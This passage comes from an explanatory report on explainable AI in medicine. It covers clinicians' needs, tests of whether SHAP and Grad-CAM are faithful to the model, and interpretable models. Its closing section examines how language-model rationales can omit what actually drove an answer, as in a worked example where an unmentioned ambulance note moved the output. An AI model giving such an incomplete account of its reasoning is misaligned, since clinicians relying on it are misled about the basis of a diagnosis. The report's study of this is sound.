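The first item has the broadest support. The Danish psychologists liked seeing the factors for and against each suggestion. In one case, an invented patient was afraid of bridges and heights but had low total scores on the questionnaires. Several psychologists overlooked his answer that he had a phobia until the tool's explanation pointed to it.

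Clinicians also checked whether the findings that drove a prediction matched their own reasoning. Ten of the 15 people Haas and colleagues interviewed said the SHAP chart did. One psychologist trusted the tool more "because I agree with it, or it agrees with me". Such agreement is evidence that an explanation is plausible, but not that it is faithful to how the model produced the prediction.

The heart specialists asked for normal ranges and trends. A nurse said the SHAP chart would be complete if it included normal ranges. A cardiologist wanted to see how values had changed over time, because a steep rise can matter more than a single reading. Another said a risk of 83% meant little on its own, but if it had risen tenfold, the patient needed an immediate call. A standard SHAP chart would not meet these requests, because it compares a patient with the average patient in the data, who may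 be quite ill.

The tool showed the psychologists its confidence in a plot. It ran each prediction 100 times with small random changes to the model and drew the spread of results as a shape, widest where most results fell. The psychologists kept confusing the words "confidence" and "uncertainty", but they read the shapes correctly. One cared less about the probability than about whether the shapes for two conditions overlapped, and thought the team should review the patient if they did. The cardiologists complained that the Anchors rule placed the patient somewhere between 67% and 100%, a range too wide for deciding which of two high-risk patients to see first.

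A confidence figure can also mislead. *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (Alattal, Khoshravan Azar and colleagues, 2025) describes an expert group that the MHRA convened to examine models predicting heart attacks. The group looked at two patients whom a neural network had classed as high-risk, one correctly and one wrongly, with a stated confidence of 97% in both cases.

All five psychologists saw the tool's inability to use what patients had written in their own words as a serious limitation. Scores alone might suggest a clear case of depression, while the text showed that the patient wanted help the clinic did not offer. The psychologists also wanted to know whether a suggestion took suicide risk and the severity of the illness into account. The FDA's list of patient-specific information also includes missing inputs, which a developer can report more easily than most items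 on the list because doing so requires no theory of how the model works.

There is less evidence that clinicians want a link to guidelines. Participants in the MHRA's explainability workshop thought that clinicians want to know whether a suggestion fits accepted practice. *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration* (Mertz, Toskovich and colleagues, 2025) reviews 40 studies, including one in which ear, nose and throat doctors said they would trust AI that agreed with their own judgement and with expert analysis. A guideline is one way to show agreement with experts, but a specialist's opinion might have satisfied these doctors just as well.

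Clinicians disagreed most about advice on what to do next. Six of the clinicians Haas and colleagues interviewed thought the counterfactuals could suggest a treatment, since they show which changes would lower the predicted risk. Others thought this dangerous. In one counterfactual the risk fell because the patient's haemoglobin was higher, and a cardiologist worried that somebody would respond by giving a blood transfusion, which would be the wrong treatment. The same cardiologist objected that a sodium level of 155 would be incompatible with life. The MHRA's expert group saw a counterfactual in which a patient's risk of a heart attack fell partly because his age was lower.

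The model's output for our 71-year-old would fall to 38% if his oxygen saturation were 97%. A nurse could probably raise the reading by giving him oxygen, but he would be no less likely to have pneumonia. Advice on the next step therefore has to come from medical knowledge of cause and effect, which a counterfactual about the model does not contain.

### What they want to know before using a system

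Clinicians need some information only once, and the most basic is how to read the display. Several of the heart specialists did not understand the units on the SHAP chart, and six of the 15 misread the three counterfactuals as measurements taken one after another. A short explanation usually cleared up the SHAP chart, and few people wanted to know much about the mathematics. One cardiologist suggested using counterfactuals in training, where clinicians would have time to work through them. Haas and colleagues also support training clinicians before they use an AI tool, citing a 2019 study by Cai and colleagues on what medical practitioners need when they are introduced to one.

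Clinicians also want evidence that the system works. The psychologists liked their tool's explanations but had not seen any test results for it, and two pointed out that they did not know how valid it was or that the studies had yet to be done. They wanted evaluation to continue once the tool was in use, so a single training session cannot cover all the system-level information. Five of the heart specialists said that trust takes a long time to build, and that explanations can help build it but cannot replace experience.

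In a few settings, clinicians come close to saying that tested accuracy would be enough. Alattal and colleagues report that the clinicians in the MHRA's expert group were more interested in a model's overall performance and regulatory approval than in technical details. The clinicians did want to know which features a system relied on, but a manual could provide that information. Mertz and colleagues list a Swedish study of a tool for detecting melanoma in primary care, where the main factors in trust included diagnostic accuracy, certification and a recommendation from dermatologists. They also list an Australian study that found explainability did not improve laboratory staff's trust in AI advice.

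The psychologists' willingness to let the tool act unchecked depended on what was at stake. Some would let it send clear cases to an interview without checking them first, but one thought it unethical to let it turn anyone away. A psychologist would usually notice at the interview if the tool had sent a patient there by mistake, but a mistaken rejection might never be discovered.

Hatherley and colleagues suggested that clinicians might give up some accuracy in return for reasons. To measure how much, researchers would have to offer them a choice between an interpretable system and a more accurate black box, which neither Haas and colleagues nor Kelly and colleagues did.

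### Specialty, experience and time pressure

In the 1980 survey, different groups of physicians made much the same demands. Clinicians differ more once they have a particular explanation to look at. In Pavia, infectious disease specialists chose SHAP as the most suitable explanation for 72% of their cases, while emergency physicians chose it for 44% and the decision tree for 36%. One emergency physician, who thought aloud as he worked, liked the tree because it resembled the flowcharts he and his colleagues carry in their heads. An infectious disease specialist who also thought aloud felt that the main thing missing was the chance to see the patient.

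These percentages are uncertain because each specialty had only five clinicians. One person who chose SHAP every time would account for 20 percentage points. Bergomi and colleagues also had two clinicians rate each patient independently, and no pair reached even moderate agreement about any of the three methods, so personal taste may matter as much as specialty.

Experience seems to affect how much detail clinicians want. Those in Pavia with at least 10 years' experience were almost evenly split between SHAP (48%) and the tree (44%). Many of the German heart specialists found the Anchors rule, which used only two blood values, too simple to be worth reading, and an internist reported already knowing what was in it. Such rules may still help clinicians who know less about the field. One cardiologist thought a rule like this would be useful in an unfamiliar field, and another could imagine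 putting it in a letter to a general practitioner.

Clinicians want less explanation when they are short of time. The two who thought aloud in Pavia spent an average of 17 seconds on each SHAP chart and more than 30 on each decision tree. One of the Danish psychologists expected to look only at the probability plot and to open the rest if the answer was not clear-cut. Eight of the heart specialists wanted several explanations available, and one described a SHAP chart that appeared automatically, with the counterfactuals a click away. Röber, Goedhart and Birbil (2025) interviewed clinicians from various fields for *Clinicians' Voice*. These clinicians also found SHAP the easiest to read, and they found counterfactuals more informative but more demanding.

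However, clinicians do not always find bar charts quick to read. Those in the MHRA's expert group thought LIME charts, which look much like SHAP charts, would take too long to interpret in a busy clinic, though the data scientists considered them simple. One reason may be that the heart attack models had 22 variables, compared with seven in the German prototype. The clinicians also wanted to know how a combination of findings made a patient high-risk, which a separate bar for each finding does not show well.

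### A display for the 60% estimate

A developer who acted on these requests might show our patient's physician something like the table below. The first six rows would appear automatically, and she could open the last two. The entries are again invented.

| Item | What the screen would show |
|---|---|
| Estimate and confidence | Pneumonia 60% (range 45% to 75%); department average 10% |
| Findings for | X-ray +24 points, oxygen +18, temperature +12 |
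| Findings against | Heart rate −4 |
| Normal ranges and trends | Oxygen 91% (normal 95% or above; 96% at a check-up in May); temperature 38.7 °C (normal below 37.5 °C) |
| Not used | White cell count (not measured); notes on his medical history; the May oxygen reading |
| Next step | Look at the lower right lung on the X-ray; consider a white cell count |
| On request: guideline | The hospital's pneumonia guideline, with the criteria he meets |
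| On request: counterfactual | With oxygen at 97%, the output would be 38% |

This would help her avoid double counting. She based her own estimate on the fever and the low oxygen, and she can now see that the largest contribution came from the X-ray, which she has not yet looked at. The suggested next step is to review it.

His oxygen was 96% in May, so the trend shows that the low reading is new. If it had been 91% in May as well, she would have a good reason to discount the 18 points that the system added for the low reading. But the system was not given the May reading, and the display has to show this, or she might assume that the 60% already reflected the fall.

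Only the findings for and against, and the counterfactual, are case-level explanations. Most of the other rows would be just as useful if the model were completely opaque, so much of what clinicians ask for does not require explaining the model.

The display should also state, beside the number, how many of the test patients with an output near 60% had pneumonia. This fact describes the system as a whole, but the clinician is more likely to use it there than in a manual.

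### Preferences and better decisions

Clinicians can tell an interviewer whether a chart is clear, but they cannot tell by looking at it whether it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction. They may also misunderstand what the chart shows. Nine of the 15 people whom Haas and colleagues interviewed thought that the SHAP chart contained information about the accuracy of the prediction, although SHAP charts do not show how often the model is right.

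The study in Pavia suggests that clinicians can like an explanation without using it well. Bergomi and colleagues chose the cases so that half of the predictions were wrong. The clinicians knew that some were wrong but still agreed with 86% of the predictions. Even if they accepted every correct prediction, they must also have accepted at least 36 of the 50 wrong ones, or 72%.

This does not prove that the explanations misled the clinicians. Nobody judged the same patients without explanations, so we do not know how many wrong predictions the clinicians would have accepted anyway. The wrong predictions also seemed to involve harder cases, and "wrong" meant only that the prediction differed from what the hospital had decided during the pandemic. Each clinician also saw the five correct predictions first, and may have come to trust the system before seeing the wrong ones.

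SHAP was popular, but Bergomi and colleagues suggest that a chart so easy to read could encourage clinicians to rely on it too much, and that the decision tree might make them think harder. They could not test this, because the clinicians said whether they agreed with a prediction only after seeing all three explanations.

Interviews are also poor at finding needs that clinicians do not know they have. A clinician would probably not ask, unprompted, for the warning about X-ray machines that users of the Mount Sinai model needed. Bergomi and colleagues recommend that future studies record clinicians' decisions before and after they see each explanation. Controlled experiments can do this, and in some, clinicians' behaviour does not match what they say they want.

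## Technical tests of explanations for scores and images

Researchers with access to a model can test whether an explanation is faithful to it without involving clinicians. They can change an input and check whether the output changes as the explanation implies, or randomize the model's parameters and check whether the explanation changes. Feature attributions and heat maps have had mixed results in these tests, partly because they address narrower questions than a physician is likely to ask.

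### The Shapley value of a fever

SHAP uses the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 as a fair way to divide the winnings of a game among cooperating players. In a diagnostic model, the players are the findings and the winnings are the rise in the output. Suppose a simplified pneumonia model uses only two findings from our 71-year-old, his fever and his low oxygen.

| Findings present | Model's output |
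|---|---|
| Neither | 10% |
| Fever alone | 20% |
| Low oxygen alone | 30% |
| Both | 60% |

The two findings together raise the output by 50 points. If we add the fever first, it adds 10 points, raising the output from 10% to 20%. If we add it after the low oxygen, it adds 30 points, raising the output from 30% to 60%. There is no reason to prefer either order, so the fever's Shapley value is the average, 20 points. Low oxygen adds 20 points if it comes first and 40 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 30 points.

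With more findings, the method averages over every possible order. For a model with *n* findings, the Shapley value of finding *i* is

φ(*i*) = Σ [ |*S*|! × (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! ÷ *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* and *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

Here *S* is any set of the other findings, |*S*| is the number of findings in it, and *v*(*S*) is the model's output when given only those findings. The sum runs over every such set. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the findings in *S* come before *i*. With two findings, *S* is either empty or contains the other finding, and each case has a weight of one half.

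SHAP values always add up to the difference between the patient's output and the starting point, as *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) notes. This makes a SHAP chart look like a complete account, even though a difference of 50 could be divided in many other ways, including 25 and 25.

We can also describe this model as starting at 10%, then adding 10 points for fever, 20 for low oxygen, and another 20 if the patient has both. The Shapley value splits the last 20 points equally between the two findings, so the chart does not show that the combination mattered. The clinicians in the MHRA's expert group wanted to know about such combinations.

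### What the points do not mean

If the fever went away, the output would fall by 30 points, from 60% to 30%, though a physician might assume it would fall by the 20 points shown for fever. The physician might also not realize that the model would give only 10 points for the same fever in a patient with normal oxygen. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes printing a plain-language card beside the SHAP chart to warn physicians when the value for one finding depends on the others. The warning would be unnecessary for a purely additive model, where each finding contributes a fixed amount whatever else is present.

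The points, like the counterfactual for his oxygen reading, describe the model and not causes in the patient. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* adds that a finding with a large value may only stand in for something nobody measured. The review *Integration of Multi-Omics in AI-Based Models for Predictive Oncology* describes SHAP as by far the most widely adopted attribution method in medicine and warns against treating its popularity as evidence of causal validity.

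The developer must also choose a starting point, or baseline. The calculation above compares our patient with someone who has neither finding. If the developer compared him with a patient who had the same fever but normal oxygen, the starting point would be 20%, the fever would receive no points, and low oxygen would receive all 40 remaining points. Both charts would be correct. A physician who has already taken the fever into account would probably prefer the second, but a standard SHAP chart uses the average patient in the data as the baseline.

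*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites a more extreme case involving integrated gradients, another attribution method that needs a baseline. For the same model and input, most features had opposite signs under two common baselines. The paper argues that this is a fault only if researchers hide their choice of baseline or present the result as the only correct one, since different baselines answer different questions. This seems right, but it means a chart with no stated baseline is close to meaningless.

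Correlated findings cause a harder problem. Calculating *v*(*S*) requires the model's output when some findings are unknown, but most models cannot run with missing values. The program can fill the gaps with values taken at random from other patients, even if this produces a nearly impossible combination of findings, or with values that usually accompany the known findings.

Suppose a different model ignores temperature and gives 10% for normal oxygen and 60% for low oxygen. Suppose also that fever and low oxygen always occur together, in so few patients that the average output stays close to 10%. If the program fills gaps at random, fever receives nothing and low oxygen receives about 50 points. If it fills them with the values that usually accompany the known findings, fever is enough to infer low oxygen, so each receives about 25 points even though the model never used fever. *Local Additive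 Feature Attribution* confirms that, for perfectly correlated features, the two versions can differ by an arbitrary factor.

Filling gaps at random is more faithful to the model in this example. The other version describes how informative each finding is about the output, which is reasonable to want to know, but it would mislead a physician trying to avoid counting the fever twice. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) proves that even exact calculation need not give equal credit to near-duplicate inputs, such as oxygen readings from a finger clip and from a blood sample.

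### Tests of feature attributions

A simple test is to run SHAP twice on the same model and case. The heart attack models that the MHRA's expert group examined had 22 inputs, which form more than four million sets. For many kinds of model, programs therefore estimate the Shapley values from a sample of these sets. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) repeated the calculation with the same model and case. They found substantial changes in the top-ranked features, including the first, even when the model was highly confident. A list of "key variables", which the FDA's guidance encourages developers to display, might therefore change when the physician reloads the page.

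Replacing the comparison patients with a few typical ones made SHAP results more consistent across runs, but it could also move them away from the results for the full set of patients, so a more consistent explanation is not necessarily more accurate. Hwang and colleagues recommend treating a single SHAP result as one draw from a range of possible results. A display could show that range, though this would make the chart harder to read.

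In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) tested whether they could rebuild a model's predictions from its explanations. They added up the effects that an explanation assigned to the features and compared the total with the model's output on unseen data. They tested SHAP, LIME and two other methods on 13 real and nine artificial datasets. SHAP did best on real data with dependent features. When features were independent, it did slightly worse than partial dependence plots, which show how the average output changes as one feature varies.

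This is a point in SHAP's favour, since real medical findings usually depend on one another. But the test only shows which method gives the best additive summary, and even that summary may be poor for some patients. No sum of separate effects can reproduce our table for fever and low oxygen. If fever adds 10 points and low oxygen adds 20, a patient with both would be at 40%, but the model gives 60%.

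Researchers can also retrain the model and see whether its explanations change. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026) examines models built from many small decision trees, which are often used with medical records. When several inputs carry nearly the same information, such as a tumour's radius, perimeter and area, each tree's choice among them is almost arbitrary. A new random seed can swap their SHAP rankings while accuracy stays about the same. *Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2026) reports that the two blood pressure readings ranked as the most important predictors in one model trained on data from the Framingham heart study, but at the bottom in some retrained versions.

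These results show that a SHAP chart may contain little information about the disease, because the chart for another equally accurate model could attribute the same estimate to quite different findings. They do not show that SHAP is unfaithful. The sister models may have relied on different findings, and faithful charts would then differ.

Rankings are sometimes more stable. *Enhancing SHAP Explainability for Diagnostic and Prognostic ML Models in Alzheimer Disease* (2026) found consistent rankings across models that diagnosed the disease and models that predicted its course. It warns against assuming the same for other tasks and suggests that some of the stability may come from how clinics collect data.

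Participants in the MHRA's workshop had proposed checking whether different explanation methods agree. *Lightweight structure-aware explanations for rule-based models*, which concerns the risks of radiotherapy for breast cancer, does this and also measures how changing the inputs affects the output. It repeats SHAP and LIME with five random seeds.

### How Grad-CAM colours an X-ray

Grad-CAM is probably the best-known method for making heat maps from medical images. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, applied it to a network that reads chest X-rays of 320 × 320 pixels. For a pneumonia score, it works as follows:

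1. The network processes the image. Its final feature layer produces 1,024 grids of 10 × 10 numbers, each recording where some learned pattern appears.
2. For each grid, the program calculates how much the pneumonia score would change if the numbers in the grid rose slightly. It averages this over the 100 cells to get one weight for the grid.
3. It multiplies every grid by its weight and adds the 1,024 results together, cell by cell.
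4. It sets negative totals to zero.
5. It stretches the resulting grid over the X-ray and turns the numbers into colours.

As a formula, the map is max(0, Σ *w*ₖ*A*ₖ), where *A*ₖ is grid number *k* and *w*ₖ is its weight.

These steps limit what a map can show. Each cell covers a square of 32 × 32 pixels, so a small nodule may fill only part of one. Step 4 discards the evidence against pneumonia. The network computes each cell from a much wider area of the image than the square it covers, so a coloured cell does not prove that the evidence lay directly underneath.

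For networks with a simple final stage like this one, Grad-CAM is still faithful in one sense, because the numbers in the map before step 4 add up to the pneumonia score, apart from a constant and a scaling factor. Chapagai and colleagues conclude that the map rearranges evidence already included in the score. A physician who treats the map as a second piece of evidence for pneumonia is therefore counting the same evidence twice.

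### Scrambling the network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests that a heat map method should pass easily. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input. This gradually destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explains the network's reasoning should change.

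Grad-CAM's maps changed, as did plain gradient maps, which show how sensitive the score is to each pixel. But the maps from Guided Backpropagation, which traces only positive signals back to the pixels, stayed the same even when the network retained nothing from its training. The maps from Guided Grad-CAM, which combines Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation, also stayed the same. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The signs of its values changed almost at once, but a person could still make out the bird in the map of a bird image.

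In the second test, they shuffled the labels on the training images and trained a new network. It memorised the shuffled labels with over 95% accuracy but did no better than chance on new images. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of the image.

Adebayo and colleagues compared such maps with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without a trained model, and found that the two looked very similar. This is a reason for caution about examples like the one in the review *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, which describes maps showing the contours of a brain tumour on MRI scans. Those maps may well have reflected the model's reasoning, but an edge detector would also have found the contours.

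The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) treats passing the weight test as only a minimum requirement, because a map can depend on the weights and still misrepresent what they do. Whether a method passes can also depend on the threshold researchers choose. In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) repeated the test on chest X-rays and passed a method if scrambling the weights changed its map at least as much as switching to a different patient's image would. Guided Backpropagation passed by this standard.

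More recently, Chapagai and colleagues ran the test on Grad-CAM with the network described above and with a vision transformer, a newer design that divides the image into patches. Grad-CAM passed on both networks, because scrambling the output layer left almost no correlation between the old maps and the new ones (0.03 and −0.13).

### Comparisons with radiologists' markings

A more familiar test is whether the colour falls where a radiologist would point. Arun and colleagues tested eight methods on finding collapsed lungs and pneumonia, scoring each map from 0 to 1 by how well it picked out the area experts had marked. For pneumonia, the methods scored between 0.160 and 0.519, while RetinaNet, a network trained specifically to locate abnormalities, scored 0.596. For collapsed lungs, the best map scored 0.224, while a comparable specialist network scored 0.404.

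A map that ignored the patient and always marked the average position of pneumonia in earlier X-rays scored 0.465, higher than seven of the eight methods. Only XRAI matched the experts' markings better, but it failed the weight test and was one of the methods least sensitive to what the network had learned.

Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, compared seven heat-map methods with radiologists on ten findings. Two radiologists drew the outlines treated as correct, and a separate group drew its own for comparison. Grad-CAM was generally the best method. In the July 2022 version of the study, its overlap with the correct outlines was on average 26.6% worse than the second group's, and the hottest point on its map fell inside the outline 29.4% less often. The gap was widest for findings that were small, had complicated shapes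 or appeared in several places. Grad-CAM's overlap was 76% worse than the radiologists' for lung lesions, but better than theirs for consolidation, the filling of air spaces that pneumonia often causes. According to Ridley, in *Solving the 'black box'*, the researchers concluded that heat maps were not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions.

These comparisons measure plausibility and bear on faithfulness only indirectly. Saporta and colleagues' network was excellent at detecting tubes, pacemakers and other devices, but the hottest point on its maps fell on the device only 36% of the time. Grad-CAM may have failed to show what the network used, or the network may have relied on something else that such patients' X-rays have in common, which Grad-CAM showed correctly. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to know whether the model or the method is at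 fault. If the network did rely on something other than the device, a more faithful map would get a worse score.

Grad-CAM still locates findings less accurately than radiologists when used with newer networks. On 520 findings from the same collection of X-rays, Chapagai and colleagues found that Grad-CAM's hottest point was inside the correct outline 57.5% of the time with the older type of network and 38.1% with the transformer, compared with 88.8% for radiologists. Results on three-dimensional scans can be worse. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a radiologist judged 150 Grad-CAM maps from a conventional network. Only 37 highlighted a slice that contained the lesion, and none accurately marked its core.

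In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) reviewed 51 studies. They associated explanations such as heat maps with better perceptions among clinicians, but the relationship between these explanations and decisions was less clear.

### Removing what the map highlights

Deletion tests measure faithfulness more directly. Researchers divide the image into patches, remove the patch that the heat map ranks highest, and run the model again. They continue down the ranking and plot the model's confidence after each removal. If the map is faithful, confidence should fall quickly, leaving a small area under the curve. An insertion test starts from an empty image and restores the highest-ranked patches first, so a faithful map should produce a large area.

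It is hard to decide what "removing" a patch means. If researchers paint it black, the model's confidence may drop because the image is unlike anything it saw in training. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, tested how much this matters, using a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as malignant, benign or free of lesions. They painted patches black or white, or filled them with the darkest value in the image. They also tried attention masking, which excludes the patch from the transformer's calculation. The table gives the area under the deletion curve for a random ranking and three of the methods, where lower is better.

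| Ranking of patches | Black | Darkest value | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |

All three methods perform about as well as a random ranking when patches are blacked out, but clearly better than random when attention masking is used. HiResCAM, a variant of Grad-CAM designed to be more faithful, scores slightly worse than random with black patches and much better with attention masking, although its maps are the same in both tests. Poolpol and colleagues consider attention masking the most principled choice, which is convincing because it leaves the rest of the image unchanged. A deletion test result is therefore of little use to a hospital unless the manufacturer also reports how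 it removed the patches.

Grad-CAM did well here, although it had located lesions poorly in the other study of three-dimensional scans. The results do not contradict each other, because the two studies used Grad-CAM on different networks. A map's appearance was a poor guide to its performance. Poolpol and colleagues found that most methods highlighted the lesion in an example of cancer, yet their deletion scores differed substantially. In cases without a lesion, Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout produced noticeably different maps but similar scores.

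The study's model classified only 57% of the test scans correctly. The study argues that explanations should be faithful regardless of how accurate the model is. This is true by definition, but the methods might rank differently on a more accurate model.

### Looking for errors at another hospital

Even a faithful heat map may not help a physician recognise a wrong diagnosis. Chapagai and colleagues examined this. They trained two networks on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and tested them on new patients from the NIH, Stanford Hospital and two hospitals in Hanoi. Each network made 303,768 decisions about whether an X-ray showed a particular finding. Depending on the network and the site, between 47% and 66% of the positive calls were wrong.

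For each positive call, they measured how strongly the heat map concentrated on the chest by dividing the share of the colour that fell on the chest by the share of the image that the chest occupied. If the chest fills 60% of an image and receives 96% of the colour, the result is 1.6, which is about the typical value for the older type of network. If a heat map concentrated on the right part of the body is a sign of a correct diagnosis, correct calls should have higher values than wrong ones.

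At the NIH, the older network's heat maps did not distinguish its correct calls from its wrong ones. In pairs of one correct and one wrong call, the correct call had the higher heat-map value 48% of the time, about what chance would produce. The network's confidence, measured by how far its score was above the threshold for a positive call, was higher for the correct call 65% of the time. In Hanoi, the figures were 62% for the heat maps and 69% for confidence.

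Chapagai and colleagues then used half of the NIH test patients to build an error detector from measures of confidence, and added the heat map measure. This never improved the detector by more than about one percentage point on the same scale, and in Hanoi it made the older network's detector worse. At the NIH, maps concentrated on the chest were slightly more likely to accompany errors, after allowing for confidence. In Hanoi they were more likely to accompany correct calls, so the rule learned at the NIH was wrong there. SHAP and LIME showed a similar shift between hospitals.

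The heat maps did contain some information about findings that the model had missed. When Chapagai and colleagues rebuilt the detector with labelled cases from Stanford, adding the maps improved its performance on missed findings by three to five percentage points. A hospital would have to collect and label its own cases to get this benefit, and they think the hospital would do better to use those cases to adjust the model's thresholds.

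Whether the colour falls on the chest is a crude measure, and this is an important limitation of the study. A radiologist might notice that the colour covers a rib or an old scar instead of the cloudy area beside it, but Chapagai and colleagues did not ask any radiologists to use the maps. Still, a heat map over the lungs would reassure a busy physician, and most of the wrong calls in this study also had one.

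### The COVID-19 models that read the labels

Heat maps have been more useful to developers, for example in finding that the COVID-19 models relied on the letter "R" or on the patient's position. According to Abgrall and colleagues, DeGrave and colleagues found these shortcuts by combining heat maps with a generative adversarial network, a type of model that can produce altered versions of an image. The heat maps showed which areas influenced the prediction, and the altered images showed which features distinguished one class from the other.

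Combining the methods helps because each covers a weakness of the other. A heat map can highlight the letter, but it cannot easily show that a model relies on the patient's position, which affects the whole image. An altered image can show a change in position, but developers still have to confirm that the model responds to it. They can do this by erasing the letter or replacing it with one from another hospital, running the model again, and comparing the results over many X-rays.

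Our physician has one X-ray and one map. Suppose the map shows a large patch of colour over the lower right lung and a small one on the "R". She would probably ignore the small patch, and she could not tell whether the letter had added 2 points to the output or 40. If the model relied on how the man was positioned, his map might look normal. McCradden and Stedman say that neither heat maps nor Shapley values are proven to explain how a model reached its prediction for a specific patient.

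A manufacturer could build the developers' experiment into the software, which would erase any lettering from each X-ray, run the model again, and warn her only if the output changed by more than a few points. This would be a faithful case-level explanation, but it would catch only the shortcuts someone had thought to test for.

### The pneumonia model and the patients with asthma

The best-known argument for inherently interpretable models comes from a 2015 paper by Rich Caruana and colleagues. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which patients with pneumonia were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. One model consisted of rules that people could read, including one that linked asthma to a lower risk of dying.

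The rule described the data correctly. Doctors had sent patients with both pneumonia and asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. But a hospital that followed the rule might have sent such patients home without that treatment. A neural network was the most accurate model in the project, but the researchers decided not to use it because it had probably learned the same pattern and they could not tell what other patterns it might contain.

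This case suggests that tested accuracy is not enough. Testing the model on more records from the same hospitals would not have exposed the error, because the patients with asthma in those records had also received intensive care. The model correctly predicted outcomes under existing practice and became dangerous only if doctors used it to change that practice. The danger is smaller for a purely diagnostic model, because a treatment decision usually cannot change whether the patient already has pneumonia.

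The researchers found the rule by reading the model before any patient depended on it. An alert doctor might also have noticed the problem from a SHAP chart that showed asthma as a reason for low risk, but probably only while treating a patient with asthma. Reading the whole model once is therefore a better safeguard than reading an explanation for each patient.

Caruana and colleagues proposed a type of model that adds up a separate curve for each finding, plus terms for some pairs. The fever and oxygen model has this form, with 10 points for fever, 20 for low oxygen and another 20 when both are present. Doctors can inspect the term for asthma and remove it without retraining the rest, although the terms for related findings may still reflect some of the same pattern.

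Even readable models can describe the same data differently. *InstaSHAP* (2025) reports training five additive models on the same hospital records. Their accuracies were all between 90.6% and 91.5%, but the curves they learned varied. A modified training procedure produced more consistent curves and an average accuracy of 91.3%, versus 91.1% with the ordinary one. Each of the five models' curves accurately show how that model makes its predictions, but a doctor asking how age affects risk might get a somewhat different answer from each.

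### Whether interpretability costs accuracy

How much accuracy is lost by using an interpretable model instead of an opaque one depends partly on which interpretable model is used. In the pneumonia project of the 1990s, the neural network clearly beat logistic regression. In 2015, Caruana and colleagues reported that their interpretable additive models were about as accurate as the best methods then available. Anyone relying on the first comparison alone would have overestimated the loss.

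*Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (2026) also found that simpler models performed about as well overall as more flexible ones in its experiments. When the researchers retrained a flexible model, its estimates for individual patients could change considerably, even though its overall performance did not. A patient like ours might get 60% from one version and 45% from the next. If the treatment threshold were 50%, his treatment would depend on the random numbers used to start the training. Logistic regression was much more stable, but it can be consistently wrong where risk does not follow its simple formula.

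Developers can also make predictions more stable by averaging many models, but *Bootstrapping-based Regularisation* reports that averaging reduces interpretability. Even if each model is readable by itself, a hundred of them averaged together are not. A hospital may therefore have to give up some stability to get an interpretable model, even when interpretability does not reduce accuracy.

All this evidence concerns tabular data such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results. For such data, it is reasonable to ask a developer to show that an opaque model is better than a good interpretable one before a hospital buys it. Abgrall and colleagues list a comparison with simpler models among the things clinicians should know about a system.

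None of the comparisons above tested a readable formula on the raw pixels of an image. An X-ray of 320 × 320 pixels gives a model 102,400 numbers, and no single pixel has medical meaning on its own. A hospital could use a readable score based on what a radiologist sees in the image, but a radiologist would then have to look at every image first, which may be the work the hospital wanted the software to do.

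## Technical tests of written explanations from language models

A language model can attach a written reason to every answer with very little extra computation, so a rule that requires only an explanation with each diagnosis is easy to satisfy. But the explanation may contain nothing true about how the model reached the diagnosis. Researchers test this by changing the model's input and, when the answer changes, checking whether the explanation mentions the changed input.

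### Four kinds of text

A physician may see four kinds of text beside a diagnosis, and they relate to the answer in different ways.

| Text | How the software produces it | Could it have influenced the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning written before the answer | The model writes out steps and continues from them to an answer | Yes |
| Summary of that reasoning | A model shortens the steps for display | No, although the original steps could |
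| Justification written afterwards | The model answers first and then gives reasons | No |
| Cited sources | The model finds documents before answering, or adds references to a finished answer | Only if it read them first |

A language model writes text one piece at a time, and each piece depends on everything before it. Reasoning written before the answer, called a chain of thought, can therefore affect the answer. A justification written afterwards cannot affect the answer, though it might still correctly describe what led to it.

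Users of commercial products often don't see the full chain of thought. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) explains that the software may hide it, have a smaller model summarise it, or show only a label such as "analysing". According to *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (Linzmayer and Elhadad, 2026), the companies behind the leading models withhold the full text. A summary can be wrong because it doesn't match the reasoning, or because the reasoning doesn't match what produced the answer.

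### A line missing from the rationale

Suppose a language model read our 71-year-old's notes and X-ray report, produced the 60%, and gave this rationale: "A temperature of 38.7 °C, an oxygen saturation of 91% and a shadow at the right base suggest pneumonia." All three findings are in the record, and few physicians would object to the argument.

The notes also contain a line from the ambulance crew, "Impression: pneumonia," which the rationale doesn't mention. When the developer deletes that line and runs the model again, the output falls from 60% to 35%.

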